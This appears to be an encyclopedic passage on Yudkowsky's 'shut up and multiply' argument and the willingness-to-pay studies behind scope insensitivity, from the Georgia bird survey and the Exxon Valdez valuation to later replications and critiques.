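# Scope insensitivity and "shut up and multiply" as moral arguments in the rationalist AI risk community

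## The ideas and people behind the slogan

Scope insensitivity, or scope neglect, is the tendency to give little or no weight to quantity when valuing a good. The best-known evidence comes from surveys, such as one in which people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a moral lesson from such findings and gave it the slogan "shut up and multiply." When lives are at stake, he argued, people should work out how many an action would save and how likely it is to save them, then follow the answer even if it feels wrong. He made the case in a handful of blog posts in 2007 and 2008. They became standard reading among the rationalists, a community that grew up around his writing and uses probability theory and the psychology of error to try to reason better. Many of the first people to organize around concerns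 about the dangers of artificial intelligence were rationalists.

The argument begins with the claim that people's feelings do not keep pace with large numbers. Nobody is a hundred times as upset by 200,000 deaths as by 2,000, so feelings are a bad guide when many lives are at stake. One should therefore multiply the number of lives by the probability of saving them and choose the option with the larger result. Human extinction would mean a greater loss of life than any other disaster, especially if the count includes everyone who would otherwise have been born later, so preventing it comes first. Each step needs its own support. What people say in a survey they would pay does not settle what they ought to value, and a reason to distrust a feeling is not enough to justify replacing it with arithmetic. Even someone who accepts the multiplication needs to estimate how likely extinction is,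 and how much anyone can do about it, before making its prevention the top priority.

### Expected value, utilitarianism, aggregation and existential risk

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone can either take $40 in cash or toss a coin for $100, with nothing if it lands tails. The toss has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, which is $10 more than the cash. Over a thousand such choices, a person who always tosses would collect around $50,000, and a person who always takes the cash would collect exactly $40,000. A gamble that will probably lose can still have a high expected value if the prize is big enough. One chance in a thousand of winning $100,000 has an expected value of $100, twice that of the coin toss, although it wins nothing 999 times out of 1,000.

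Plenty of sensible people would still take the $40, which economists usually explain by saying that extra money matters less the more a person already has. The first $40 may buy the week's food and the next $60 something less urgent. Economists therefore often calculate expected utility instead of expected dollars, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Yudkowsky makes no such allowance for lives, and much of the argument depends on this. *Feeling Moral*, the book version of Yudkowsky's January 2008 post, states in parentheses that lives saved do not diminish in marginal utility, which means that the five-hundredth person rescued counts for as much as the first.

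Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally. Yudkowsky calls himself a utilitarian, with reservations, and uses the word in a way of his own. Paul Gowder, another contributor to the same blog, had complained that Yudkowsky appealed to utilitarian intuitions without arguing for them. Yudkowsky replied in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008) with a list of seven things the word might mean, and fully accepted four of them:

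- Two harmful events are worse than one.
- Two independent occurrences of a harm are exactly twice as bad as one.
- A 50% chance of something bad should weigh exactly half as much as the certainty of it.
- Given a terrible harm and a much milder one, there is some chance of the terrible harm so small that it is better to run it than to suffer the milder harm for certain.

He rejected the claim that virtuous actions always correspond to maximizing expected utility, and he was unsure about the wording of the claim that good consequences strictly determine which actions are right. He did accept four rules for adding and weighting. None of them concerns what makes a life go well, and the slogan doesn't need a theory of that as long as lives are what is being counted.

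Aggregation means combining the harms or benefits to different people into one total and using that total to judge which outcome is better. Yudkowsky illustrates this by saying that three lives are one and one and one, no matter how many other people exist or how they are doing. Someone can aggregate without being a utilitarian. For example, a doctor may add up deaths and judge five worse than one, but still refuse ever to kill one patient to save five.

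The word "multiply" in the slogan covers both aggregation and expected value. A one-in-ten chance of rescuing 500 people equals 50 expected lives. The 500 comes from adding people together, and the division by ten comes from weighting by probability. Someone can do one without the other. A gambler who maximizes her own expected winnings weights by probability without adding up anyone else's losses, and another person might add up lives but refuse to stake them on a long shot. Scope insensitivity is evidence about how people respond to quantity. It has no direct bearing on how they handle probability, which psychologists study with other experiments.

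An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another event that permanently destroys humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the blogs

Yudkowsky worked on artificial intelligence before he wrote about moral arithmetic. In 2000, when he was about twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He was soon writing there about "Friendly AI", his name for a machine that could be far more intelligent than people and still benefit them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to describe the objective such a machine should have.

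The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Singularity University, a separate organization, had bought the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, in late 2012, and the two agreed that the institute would change its name to avoid confusion. MIRI (2013) gave its mission, which did not change, as "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society." Writers in 2007 and 2008 called it the Singularity Institute, or SIAI.

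Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, came to write about birds and charity through his efforts to teach people to reason better. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he set up a mailing list called SL4 around 2001 and grew exasperated with members who, in his view, could not think straight. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. He then went quiet to work on AI directly, but made less progress than he wanted. So he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required, hoping to build a culture that would produce more researchers.

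His readers were therefore also potential recruits and donors for an institute that worked on what he believed was a danger to everyone alive. That gave him a stake in the conclusion that preventing extinction comes first. He was also committed to the cause before he published the argument, since *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* appeared three years before the first of the posts on scope. Neither fact makes any step of the argument false, but both are reasons to look closely at the last step, which he covers quickly.

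The teaching took place on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about people's systematic mistakes and how to correct them. Its other main contributor was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had long been interested in using betting markets to make forecasts. The earliest posts in LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* index date from 20 November 2006, and Yudkowsky's first came two days later. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had brought the term "existential risk" into use, also wrote for the blog in its first week. AI was a minor topic there. The blog's own list of topics includes psychology, economics, statistics and decision theory, followed by "even a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then."

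Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about AI. In late 2008 they argued at length over whether a single machine could improve itself so fast that it would outstrip the rest of the world. The exchange later filled much of a book by the two of them. Commenters on Overcoming Bias also objected to the moral posts from the day they appeared.

From August 2007 through May 2009 Yudkowsky published every day on Overcoming Bias, partly as an experiment in writing faster, and the blog drew around 250,000 page views a month. He recounts this in *Overcoming Bias* (2008, since updated), a page on his own website. In February 2009 he launched LessWrong, a community blog on which any member could post. He moved his old posts there as its initial content, so some posts on LessWrong are dated before the site existed. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

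LessWrong in turn brought people into effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and arithmetic to work out which uses of their money and time do the most good. In a 2014 survey of the movement, 31% of respondents had first heard of it through LessWrong. By 2020 the share had fallen to 8.2%.

### The five posts

Most of the argument appears in five of Yudkowsky's posts. The dates given for them come from two LessWrong topic pages, *Scope Insensitivity* and *Shut Up and Multiply*.

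- 14 May 2007: *Scope Insensitivity*. Yudkowsky retells the bird survey and several similar studies, and draws a moral for anyone who wants to be "an effective altruist", some years before the movement took that name.
- 18 May 2007: *One Life Against the World*. He argues that two lives are worth twice as much as one, however similar the glow from saving them.
- 30 October 2007: *Torture vs. Dust Specks*. He asks readers to choose between fifty years of torture for one person and a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people, a finite number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.
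- 22 January 2008: *Circular Altruism*. He tells readers to "shut up and multiply", and argues that people who choose the specks have preferences that run in a circle.
- 28 January 2008: *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*. He answers Gowder, and turns the slogan into a general principle.

Yudkowsky describes his posts from these years as heavily interdependent, and a reader has to piece the argument together from several of them. The step that extends it to extinction is the least developed. In *One Life Against the World*, he begs anyone who has the choice to save the world before a single life, but he mentions future generations only in passing. Other texts, some by other people, make the fuller case for putting extinction first.

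### Where the phrase comes from

The wording echoes "shut up and calculate", a phrase physicists use for the view that the equations of quantum mechanics predict experimental results so well that people should use them and stop asking what they mean. Many people credit the phrase to Richard Feynman, almost certainly wrongly. Mermin (2004), a physicist at Cornell University, traced it in *Could Feynman Have Said This?* to his own April 1989 column in *Physics Today*. He had offered it there as a one-sentence summary of the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional reading of the theory associated with Niels Bohr. He was thinking of his time as a graduate student at Harvard, where his professors answered questions about the theory's meaning with advice to get back to work.

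By 2004 Mermin had forgotten writing the line. He searched the web for its origin and found about a dozen pages that attributed it to Feynman, none with a source. He asked readers for evidence, and more than 40 wrote to him. Mermin reported in *Misattribution and the Matthew Effect* that nobody could cite a text by Feynman containing the phrase or remember hearing him use it. The "Matthew effect" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the habit of giving credit to whoever is most famous.

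Yudkowsky knew the physicists' version. *Quantum Non-Realism* (2008), which he published four months after "Circular Altruism", describes it as the best a physicist could do before anyone had thought of the correct account. His readers noticed the similarity too. In the comments on "Circular Altruism", one reader misquoted the new slogan as "shut up and calculate", and another proposed "shut up and multiply" as a tagline for the blog.

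Mermin coined his phrase to make fun of people who would not discuss a question, and later called it "snide and mindlessly dismissive." Yudkowsky meant his adaptation as serious advice. A physicist who refuses to discuss what the equations mean can at least point to a long record of confirmed predictions, and if a calculation is wrong, experiments can expose the error. But no experiment can show that someone has added up the value of lives in the wrong way, so anyone who wants the sum to overrule the feeling has to argue for the sum.

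LessWrong's editors have grown more careful about this. Their older wiki entry, *Shut up and multiply*, described the ability to trust the math even when it feels wrong as a "key rationalist skill". The later entry, last edited in September 2021, limits this to people who can tell that the intuition has probably gone wrong and the calculation has not. It advises everyone else to "do the math, then go with your gut" until they have more experience. That is a much weaker instruction, and it leaves open how anyone is supposed to tell. In both versions the editors concede that the application to torture and dust specks has been "quite contentious", and the dispute continues. In March 2026 a blogger who writes under the name Bentham's Bulldog once more defended Yudkowsky's side, against critics including Émile Torres, in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*.

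## What the willingness-to-pay studies found

The bird survey came out of preparations for a lawsuit. Economists ran it to test whether contingent valuation, a survey method, could produce figures fit for use in court.

Contingent valuation uses surveys to estimate the value of things that aren't sold. Interviewers describe a change, such as cleaner air over a national park, and explain how it would come about and how households would pay for it. They then ask for the most the household would pay, or name a price and ask whether the household would pay it. The result is the household's stated willingness to pay. It is "contingent" on the scenario because changing the description or the method of payment may change the answer.

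For ordinary goods, researchers can check such answers against real purchases. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a study of 144 households in Laramie, Wyoming, in which interviewers asked how many pints of strawberries people would buy at a given price. The hypothetical answers did not differ detectably from real purchases. Answers about other goods have been less accurate. By 2010 a review of 28 comparisons between hypothetical and cash payments had found the hypothetical figures too high by a median of 35%, as Kevin Boyle, one of the team, notes in the foreword to the second edition.

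Economists use the term passive use value, or nonuse value, for the value people place on something apart from using it, such as a coast they would pay to protect but will never visit. People who boat or fish leave evidence of how much the water is worth to them, such as their travel costs, but someone who just likes knowing the water is clean makes no purchase that could confirm what they would pay. According to Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, only surveys can measure this kind of value.

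### Why an oil spill made the method matter

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. The same year, in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, a federal court held that polluters could owe compensation for lost passive use, so Exxon could expect to owe compensation for the distress of people who had never seen the Sound. The court also found that the department had no good reason to rank contingent valuation below other ways of assessing damage.

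Alaska commissioned a survey to put a dollar value on the damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Interviewers visited homes across the United States, described the spill, and asked people whether they would vote for a one-time tax of a stated amount to fund escort ships that would prevent another spill like it. The median household was willing to pay about $30. Carson and colleagues, who ran the survey, multiplied the median by the roughly 90 million English-speaking households and got $2.8 billion. Exxon settled for $1 billion in damages and restitution, on top of more than $2 billion it had spent on response and restoration.

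A figure like that measures the harm from a particular spill only if people would have offered less to prevent a smaller one. In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had suggested that they might not. Exxon hired its own economists, including a group at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina. The group proposed an experiment that would vary the size of the harm and test whether the amounts people offered changed with it.

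### 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds

One of the economists got the idea for the survey from a newspaper, which reported that more birds had died by landing in ponds of waste oil in the middle of the country than in the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The ponds were easy to explain and less likely than the spill to stir up strong feelings. William Desvousges, who led the work, expected the survey to pass the test.

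Between 17 May and 5 June 1991, recruiters stopped shoppers at two malls in Georgia, one in the southern suburbs of Atlanta and the other in Gainesville, to the north. They collected 1,205 questionnaires from adults who were not full-time students. Nobody was paid, and the questionnaire took ten to twelve minutes. The team chose Georgia partly because it lies outside the Central Flyway, the migration route that runs from Montana and North Dakota down to Texas and New Mexico. Few of the shoppers were likely to hunt or watch the birds in question, so most of what they offered to pay would reflect passive use value.

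The booklet explained that Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico had over 250,000 ponds holding waste water and oil from drilling. Ducks and geese land on them because the region has so little fresh water, and they drown because the oil makes them sink. The government was supposedly considering a rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass the cost on to consumers in higher prices. Respondents had to consider their income, their expenses and what else they might do with the money. Then came the question: "what is the most that your household would agree to pay each year" for covers that would prevent a given number of deaths a year? (The team had tried "willing to pay" in earlier drafts and found that it confused people.)

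The team randomly assigned each shopper to one of three versions, with 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths prevented. Each version also gave that number as a share of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl, and the versions were otherwise identical.

| Deaths prevented each year | Share of the flyway's birds, as described | Usable answers | Mean payment | Standard deviation | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
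|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1%" | 288 | $80 | $187 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | "less than 1%" | 286 | $78 | $132 | $25 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | "about 2%" | 281 | $88 | $166 | $25 | 0.044 cents |

The amount people offered per bird fell by a factor of about 90 as the number of birds rose by a factor of 100. At the first group's rate of 4 cents per bird, a household in the third group would have offered $8,000 a year.

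The means are much higher than the medians because a few people offered large sums, up to $1,550. These offers remained even after Desvousges and colleagues excluded 350 of the 1,205 questionnaires, or 29%. Of the excluded respondents, 206 gave no number, and 95 answered zero for reasons that amounted to rejecting the question, such as thinking that their household should not have to pay. Another 18 offered implausible sums, nearly all of them more than a quarter of the household's income, and a statistical screen identified 31 more as outliers. Deciding which answers to exclude involves judgment, but other ways of cleaning the data gave much the same result.

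Given how widely the answers varied and how many people were in each group, people would probably pay, on average, between $21 less and $37 more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. That range allows for a modest rise but rules out a doubling, let alone anything close to a hundredfold increase. The team also used two statistical models to adjust for differences between respondents. The better-fitting model gave means of $59, $59 and $71, with no significant difference between them. The other gave $81, $80 and $123, with the mean for the largest program significantly higher than the other two, but only at the lenient 10% level. The team estimated that it would have needed 700 to 1,000 people in each group for a gap as small as the first model's to be significant.

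The amount people offered varied more with their experience and attitudes than with the number of birds. In the better-fitting model, people who had hunted waterfowl offered $42 to $112 more, depending on the group. People who considered any waterfowl death a serious problem also tended to offer more. Even so, the models explained little of the variation between households.

### The oil-spill test nobody remembers

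The same monograph contains a second experiment, which Desvousges had expected to attract more attention than the one on birds. Some shoppers considered a national plan for response centers at every port that handled oil. The centers would prevent 90% of the environmental damage from spills of under 50,000 gallons, but none from larger ones. Others considered a plan that added regional centers to the same local ones and would also prevent 75% of the damage from large spills. The second plan included everything in the first, so nobody who cared about oil spills had a reason to value it less.

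People who named their own figure offered a mean of $144 for the smaller plan and $95 for the larger. The median was $50 for both. The difference in means was statistically significant and in the opposite direction from what would be expected. Boyle and his coauthors had no explanation they could test with their data.

A separate set of shoppers answered yes or no to a single price between $10 and $1,000. In the better-fitting model, the estimated mean was $354 for the larger plan and $240 for the smaller one, but the difference was not significant. Yes-or-no answers carry much less information than figures people choose themselves, and the margins of error were so wide that the test could have missed a difference even if people valued the larger plan twice as much. Of the people who faced a price of $1,000 a year, 34% agreed to pay it, but only 3% of those who chose their own figure offered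 that much. Perhaps some of those who agreed did so because they approved of the plan and did not think very hard about the money.

This experiment "has gone virtually unnoticed," Desvousges wrote in 2010, but the bird study became famous. Its first influence was on policy. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing rules for damage claims, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to evaluate contingent valuation. In 1993 the panel concluded that such surveys could supply "useful information" about passive use if they met strict guidelines. Among other things, it required a scope test, in which researchers ask separate samples about different amounts of harm and check whether willingness to pay changes. Desvousges says the bird study played a large part in that requirement.

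### Lakes, wilderness and tap water

*Scope Insensitivity* cites several other surveys alongside the bird study. In Kahneman's, people in Toronto offered only slightly more for a cleanup of every polluted lake in Ontario than for one limited to a single region of the province. This result first raised the doubt about contingent valuation. Boyle describes the evidence Kahneman had in 1986 as weak, and he had no motive to play it down, since his own team's findings pointed the same way.

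Another survey asked about wilderness areas in four western states, which had 57 between them. Residents offered just 28% more for protecting the whole set than for protecting a single area. Taken at face value, this means the other 56 areas together were worth 28% as much as the first, or half a percent each. People did offer more to protect more, but nowhere near in proportion. Yudkowsky's references for these two results include a chapter by Daniel McFadden and Gregory Leonard, and McFadden was another of the economists who worked for Exxon.

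Lakes and wilderness areas test scope insensitivity less cleanly than birds do. Respondents saw one duck as much like another, but a well-known wilderness may matter more to people than several they have never heard of. Comparing one place with the whole set it belongs to therefore changes the kind of thing people are valuing as well as the amount.

Yudkowsky's account of the drinking water survey needs correcting. Citing Carson and Mitchell's *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys* (1995), he reports that willingness to pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23 when the risk from chlorinated water rose 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. Interviewers surveyed 230 residents of Herrin, a town of about 10,000 people in southern Illinois, in June and July 1985.

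The hazard was trihalomethanes, chemicals that form when chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water and that may cause cancer twenty or thirty years later. Herrin's water had exceeded the federal limit several times, and the water company had sent out notices, but most participants in the preliminary discussion groups knew nothing about it. Carson and Mitchell (2000), in *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks*, describe how much work it took to make such small risks understandable. They compared them with being struck by lightning, taking a single flight, and smoking a certain number of cigarettes over a lifetime. They also drew a "risk ladder", a chart that placed familiar dangers higher or lower according to their risk, and magnified its lowest rungs so that people could see the difference a water filter would make.

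Each respondent then valued three possible reductions in risk by saying how much the household's water bill could rise before they would stop supporting the filter. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a set of small reductions or a set of larger ones, so they could compare answers between groups, as in the bird study, and among the three answers each person gave.

One of the reductions was 2.43 deaths per 100,000 people. Yudkowsky gives it as 2.43 per 1,000, which makes the danger a hundred times too large. At his rate, tap water would have killed about 24 people a year in Herrin. At the correct rate, it would have killed about one person every four years.

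The lower number may be wrong as well. *Valuing Drinking Water Risk Reductions Using the Contingent Valuation Method* (Mitchell and Carson 1986, posted online 2017), the first report on the survey, lists typical risks from these chemicals as low as 0.04 deaths per 100,000. If that was also the smallest reduction the residents valued, the increase was about 60-fold, not 600-fold. Willingness to pay rose fourfold in either case. For each tenfold increase in the size of the risk reduction, it rose by about 65% if the full increase was 600-fold, and slightly more than doubled if it was 60-fold. The equivalent rise for the birds is about 5%.

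Carson and Mitchell reach the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky. Their statistical tests reject the hypothesis that people in Herrin ignored the size of the risk, and the test in the 1995 article also rejects insensitivity to scope. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because a scope test measures only whether payment rises with the benefit, while Yudkowsky is asking whether it rises anywhere near as fast as the number of lives. Someone who offers four times as much for sixty times the benefit would pass a scope test without coming close to Yudkowsky's standard.

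The Alaska survey also found some response to scale. Everyone heard the same description of the spill, but people differed in how much damage they expected from the next one. Carson and colleagues found that people who expected a great deal more damage than described would pay considerably more to prevent the next spill, and people who expected none would pay much less. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since people who worry about the environment may both expect more damage and offer more money. It does at least show that answers about passive use don't always ignore how much is at stake.

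Yudkowsky summarizes the usual finding as a linear rise in payment for an exponential rise in scope, meaning that each time the good is multiplied by a given factor, payment rises by a roughly fixed sum. The water survey could fit that description, but two prices aren't enough to establish the shape of a curve. The bird survey fits it poorly, since the first tenfold increase in birds lowered mean willingness to pay by $2 and the second raised it by $10. Neither change was distinguishable from chance.

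### Number saved and proportion saved

Much of this evidence concerns wildlife and scenery. The water survey suggests that people are somewhat more sensitive to quantity when human lives are at stake. But in a 1996 article on why people neglect quantity when they value public goods, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene found that varying the number of lives saved by a factor of ten had no effect on people's valuations, which closely matches the result for birds.

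A 1997 article by David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues is often cited alongside these studies, but its best-known result is about the proportion of lives saved. The researchers asked people to judge a health program that would save 4,500 lives in a camp of Rwandan refugees. Support was far higher when the camp held 11,000 people, so that the program would save 41% of them, than when it held 250,000 and the program would save just under 2%.

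Both programs in this experiment would save the same number of lives, but participants responded to the share of the problem that each would solve. A person who judged purely by the number of lives would have rated the programs equally. Judging by share is a separate error from ignoring differences in number, and a person could make one without the other. For example, someone might count lives accurately within a single camp and still feel that saving 4,500 people achieves little in a bigger one.

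The same article describes an experiment in which participants said how many lives a medical treatment would need to save each year to deserve funding. When the disease killed 15,000 people a year, the median answer was 9,000 lives. When it killed 290,000, the median was 100,000. The required number rose with the death toll but fell as a share of it, from 60% to about a third. Participants seem to have weighed both the number of lives saved and the share.

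Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues call this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with the senses. Under Weber's law, the smallest change a person can notice is a constant fraction of what is already there. One candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room but none in a floodlit stadium. If people perceive deaths in the same way, going from 10 to 100 feels like as big a step as going from 100 to 1,000. This explains the refugee camp results, where the same 4,500 lives are compared with a smaller or larger total, better than the bird results, because each tenfold increase in birds should still feel like a step up.

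The bird survey doesn't separate the effects of number and proportion, because both rose about a hundredfold together, the proportion from 0.02% of the flyway's birds to 2.4%. But the survey described these proportions to respondents as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%", so anyone who relied on those phrases would have seen little difference between the three programs.

### One sick child or eight

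Other experiments suggested that people may give less when there are more victims, rather than just the same amount. In 2005 the Israeli psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute towards a costly treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. The total cost was the same, so the same money would treat eight times as many children in the group. Only some participants received the children's names, ages and photographs.

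Participants gave more to a single child when they were shown the child's name and face, but identifying the eight children made essentially no difference. The single identified child also caused participants more distress than any of the alternatives, and Kogut and Ritov attributed the larger gifts to this distress. When people could compare the appeals for one child and for eight side by side, they gave more to the group. So participants did not believe, on reflection, that one child mattered more than eight. The effect appeared when each person saw only one appeal, as in the bird survey.

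The effect has not replicated well. In *Revisiting the Impact of Singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues repeated one of the 2005 experiments online with about 2,000 Americans, many times the original number. They found no evidence that people would give more to a single identified child than to a single unidentified one, or that identification had a different effect for one child than for eight.

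A related and better-known result also failed to replicate. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people gave about twice as much after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, as after reading statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the comparison with around 1,000 people and found no difference. Their participants made hypothetical donations, whereas those in 2007 gave real money, so the effect may still exist when donations are real. But the replications were large enough to detect effects of the size first reported.

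The evidence that one victim moves people more than many is therefore much weaker than it seemed in 2007, when Yudkowsky began writing about scope. His post does not depend on that claim, because the shoppers in the Georgia survey who offered $80 for 2,000 birds were not choosing between a single victim and a crowd, and no bird had a name or a photograph. The bird study supports the simpler finding that when people see one large number by itself, the amount they offer may hardly depend on how large it is.

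## Whether flat answers are a mistake

Each shopper in the Georgia bird survey saw one number of birds and named one sum, so none of them contradicted themselves. An offer of $80 a year is sensible for 2,000 birds, or for 200,000. The oddity appears only in a comparison of the groups. Since the numbers were assigned at random, people who offered $80 for 2,000 birds would probably have offered about the same for 200,000. Whether that is an error depends on what they were doing when they chose a figure, and psychologists and economists have argued about this since the 1980s.

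### What people might be paying for

*An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) argues that people value a large set by picturing a typical member of it. People answering the bird survey probably picture one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. Their feeling about that image determines how much they offer to pay, and the number of birds has little effect. Similarly, people who have held a hand in cold water judge the experience mostly by how bad a typical moment was, and largely ignore how long it lasted. If this account is right, quantity will have little effect on any measure of value, in dollars or otherwise, unless something draws people's attention to it.

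Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had offered a different explanation in 1992, which was that people pay for the moral satisfaction of having done their part, and a small program provides this just as well as a large one. In their telephone survey, one group said what they would pay for better environmental services in general, another for better preparation for disasters, and a third for rescue equipment and personnel only. Each good was supposed to include the next, yet the mean offers were $136, $152 and $123. When people in the first group divided up their total, they allotted $14 to the rescue equipment and personnel.

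In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) objects that people who heard about "environmental services" had little reason to think these included disaster preparation. The groups were also small, with 66 to 78 people each. Many economists also don't care whether people are motivated by a warm glow, as long as they really would pay. One of them, Glenn Harrison, wrote "I call my utility 'jolly'" in his reply to Kahneman and Knetsch.

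Flat answers are also correct on one reading of the question. Someone who takes it as an appeal for a donation may reason that $80 buys the same amount of netting, and so saves the same number of birds, however many ponds the whole program covers.

Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments to test these possibilities. To rule out the donation reading, they told people that the size of the program was fixed and that it would go ahead only if more than half of the respondents would pay at least their share of the cost. This did not make people more sensitive to quantity. The warm-glow hypothesis predicts that people will notice quantity when they only rate how important a problem is, since a rating involves no giving. But Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, cites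 research in which the ratings were insensitive too. He also cites a British study of car safety devices, in which tripling the reduction in risk raised payments by only 20%. Warm glow is an unlikely explanation for that result, because people buying a safer car for themselves have little reason to feel moral satisfaction.

Economists also have two ordinary explanations for flat answers. People may set aside a limited sum for good causes, and they may value extra units of a good less than the first ones. The second explanation is quite plausible for wildlife. Someone who mainly wants the flyway to go on having ducks may not much mind whether 2,000 or 200,000 of its 8.5 million birds die.

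Asking people how much compensation they would want for a loss tests both budget limits and falling value as explanations. A budget doesn't limit what people can demand, and if the first wilderness area is worth the most, they should want more than twice as much for losing two areas as for losing one. Baron and Greene found that people asked for less than twice as much for two goods. An Exxon-sponsored study by Peter Diamond, Jerry Hausman and Gregory Leonard also counts against falling value. People offered little or no more to protect three wilderness areas than to protect one. Yet others, told that one or two areas were already safe, offered just as much for the next one. If the second and third areas were still worth as much as the first, people should have offered about three times as much for all three.

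Baron and Greene favor an explanation close to the one about typical members. They think people judge how important a kind of good is and match a sum of money to it, with little regard for how much of it there is. In one experiment they asked what people would pay *for each death prevented* by a safety device. The answer was about the same whether the device prevented one death or ten per million drivers. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade cite this experiment as a case in which saving ten times as many lives had no effect on payment. But on Baron's description the price per life stayed the same, which would make ten lives worth ten times as much as one, so the experiment is a poor match for the bird result. Baron still thinks people matched a sum to "preventing deaths" and would have given much the same sum for the whole program, so he doesn't conclude that they valued lives in proportion to their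 number.

People could also give flat answers because they doubt that the larger program would work. In a Kentucky survey, people valued preserving all of the state's horse farms less than preserving 75% of them, probably because they did not believe anyone could save every farm. Carson suggests a similar explanation for the oil-spill experiment that accompanied the bird survey. The larger plan offered less complete protection from big spills than from small ones, so respondents may have thought it less effective.

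I suspect no single explanation will cover every survey.

### Seeing the numbers together

A person who reads only that 20,000 birds die each year can't easily tell whether that is a lot. If this is why answers are flat, people should respond to quantity once they see several amounts. Carson reports that they almost always do when researchers ask the same person about different levels of a good.

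Critics reply that people may put a higher price on whatever is bigger just to look consistent. A survey about Mono Lake in California suggests that people can be more discerning. Respondents put a high value on the first of three successive rises in the water level and a higher value on the second, but a much lower value on the third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers.

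Comparison can even reverse a ranking. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade describe a study of 100 visitors to a San Francisco science museum, who rated the importance of damage to coral reefs and of a rise in a bone marrow cancer among the elderly. Among people rating their first problem, the reefs scored 3.78 and the cancer 3.24. When the cancer came second and people had to consider both problems, its score rose to 4.26. The two problems differ in kind, so the study is about comparison in general and doesn't test the effect of numbers.

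In unpublished work on threatened species, Kahneman and Ritov gave people a series of messages, each reporting that some species in a nature reserve had declined by a certain percentage. People offered more when the decline was steeper, but a steeper decline added about the same amount for a well-loved species as for an unappealing one. If people were multiplying the value of an animal by the number lost, a steeper decline would have added more for the species they loved. So seeing the numbers together makes people notice quantity, but they seem to add the size of the loss as one more consideration rather than multiply by it.

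### Thirty scope tests and an argument about eagles

Carson, who had helped run Alaska's survey after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, disputed the claim that insensitivity is unavoidable. His 1997 review lists just over 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good and their valuations differed by a statistically significant margin, at least at the lenient 10% level. Nineteen involved substantial passive use value. He found "only a handful" of studies that did not clearly show a response to the amount, and he attributed those results to small samples, poor design or hurried interviews.

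Carson was hardly neutral in counting these studies. Six on the list are his own, and two more are Exxon-sponsored studies that qualify only after reanalysis by him or a colleague. The reanalyses are still useful. In the wilderness data, people offered a mean of $29 for one large area and $79 for all 57, which together had about ten times as much land. This increase is much larger than the 28% that Yudkowsky quotes from other Exxon-sponsored work. Carson also measured Kahneman's graph of the Ontario lakes result and found that people would pay about 50% more for all the lakes than for those in one region, not "only slightly" more. Nobody had published a statistical test of the difference.

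After trimming the extreme answers from the bird survey, Carson found a significant relationship between the amount people would pay and the percentage of birds saved, but he concedes that the study still counts as evidence of scope insensitivity. In *Contingent Valuation* (Carson 2012), he instead defends the shoppers who took the survey. The booklets made the three shares of the bird population sound much alike, and he thinks many professional ecologists would have answered the same way. When Michael Hanemann, another member of the Alaska team, repeated the mall survey with 1% and 10% of the birds at stake, people offered significantly more for the larger share.

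The first study to follow the NOAA panel's guidelines and include a formal scope test concerned DDT and other chemicals on the seabed off Los Angeles. In *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?*, Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996) report in-person interviews with about 2,800 Californians. One group heard that the chemicals were stopping bald eagles, peregrine falcons and two kinds of fish from reproducing normally, and that a cleanup would solve the problem in 5 years instead of 50. The other heard only about the fish, which would recover in 15 years without help. At a one-time tax of $10, 56% of the first group and 36% of the second voted for the cleanup. Deliberately conservative estimates of mean willingness to pay were $63 and $34.

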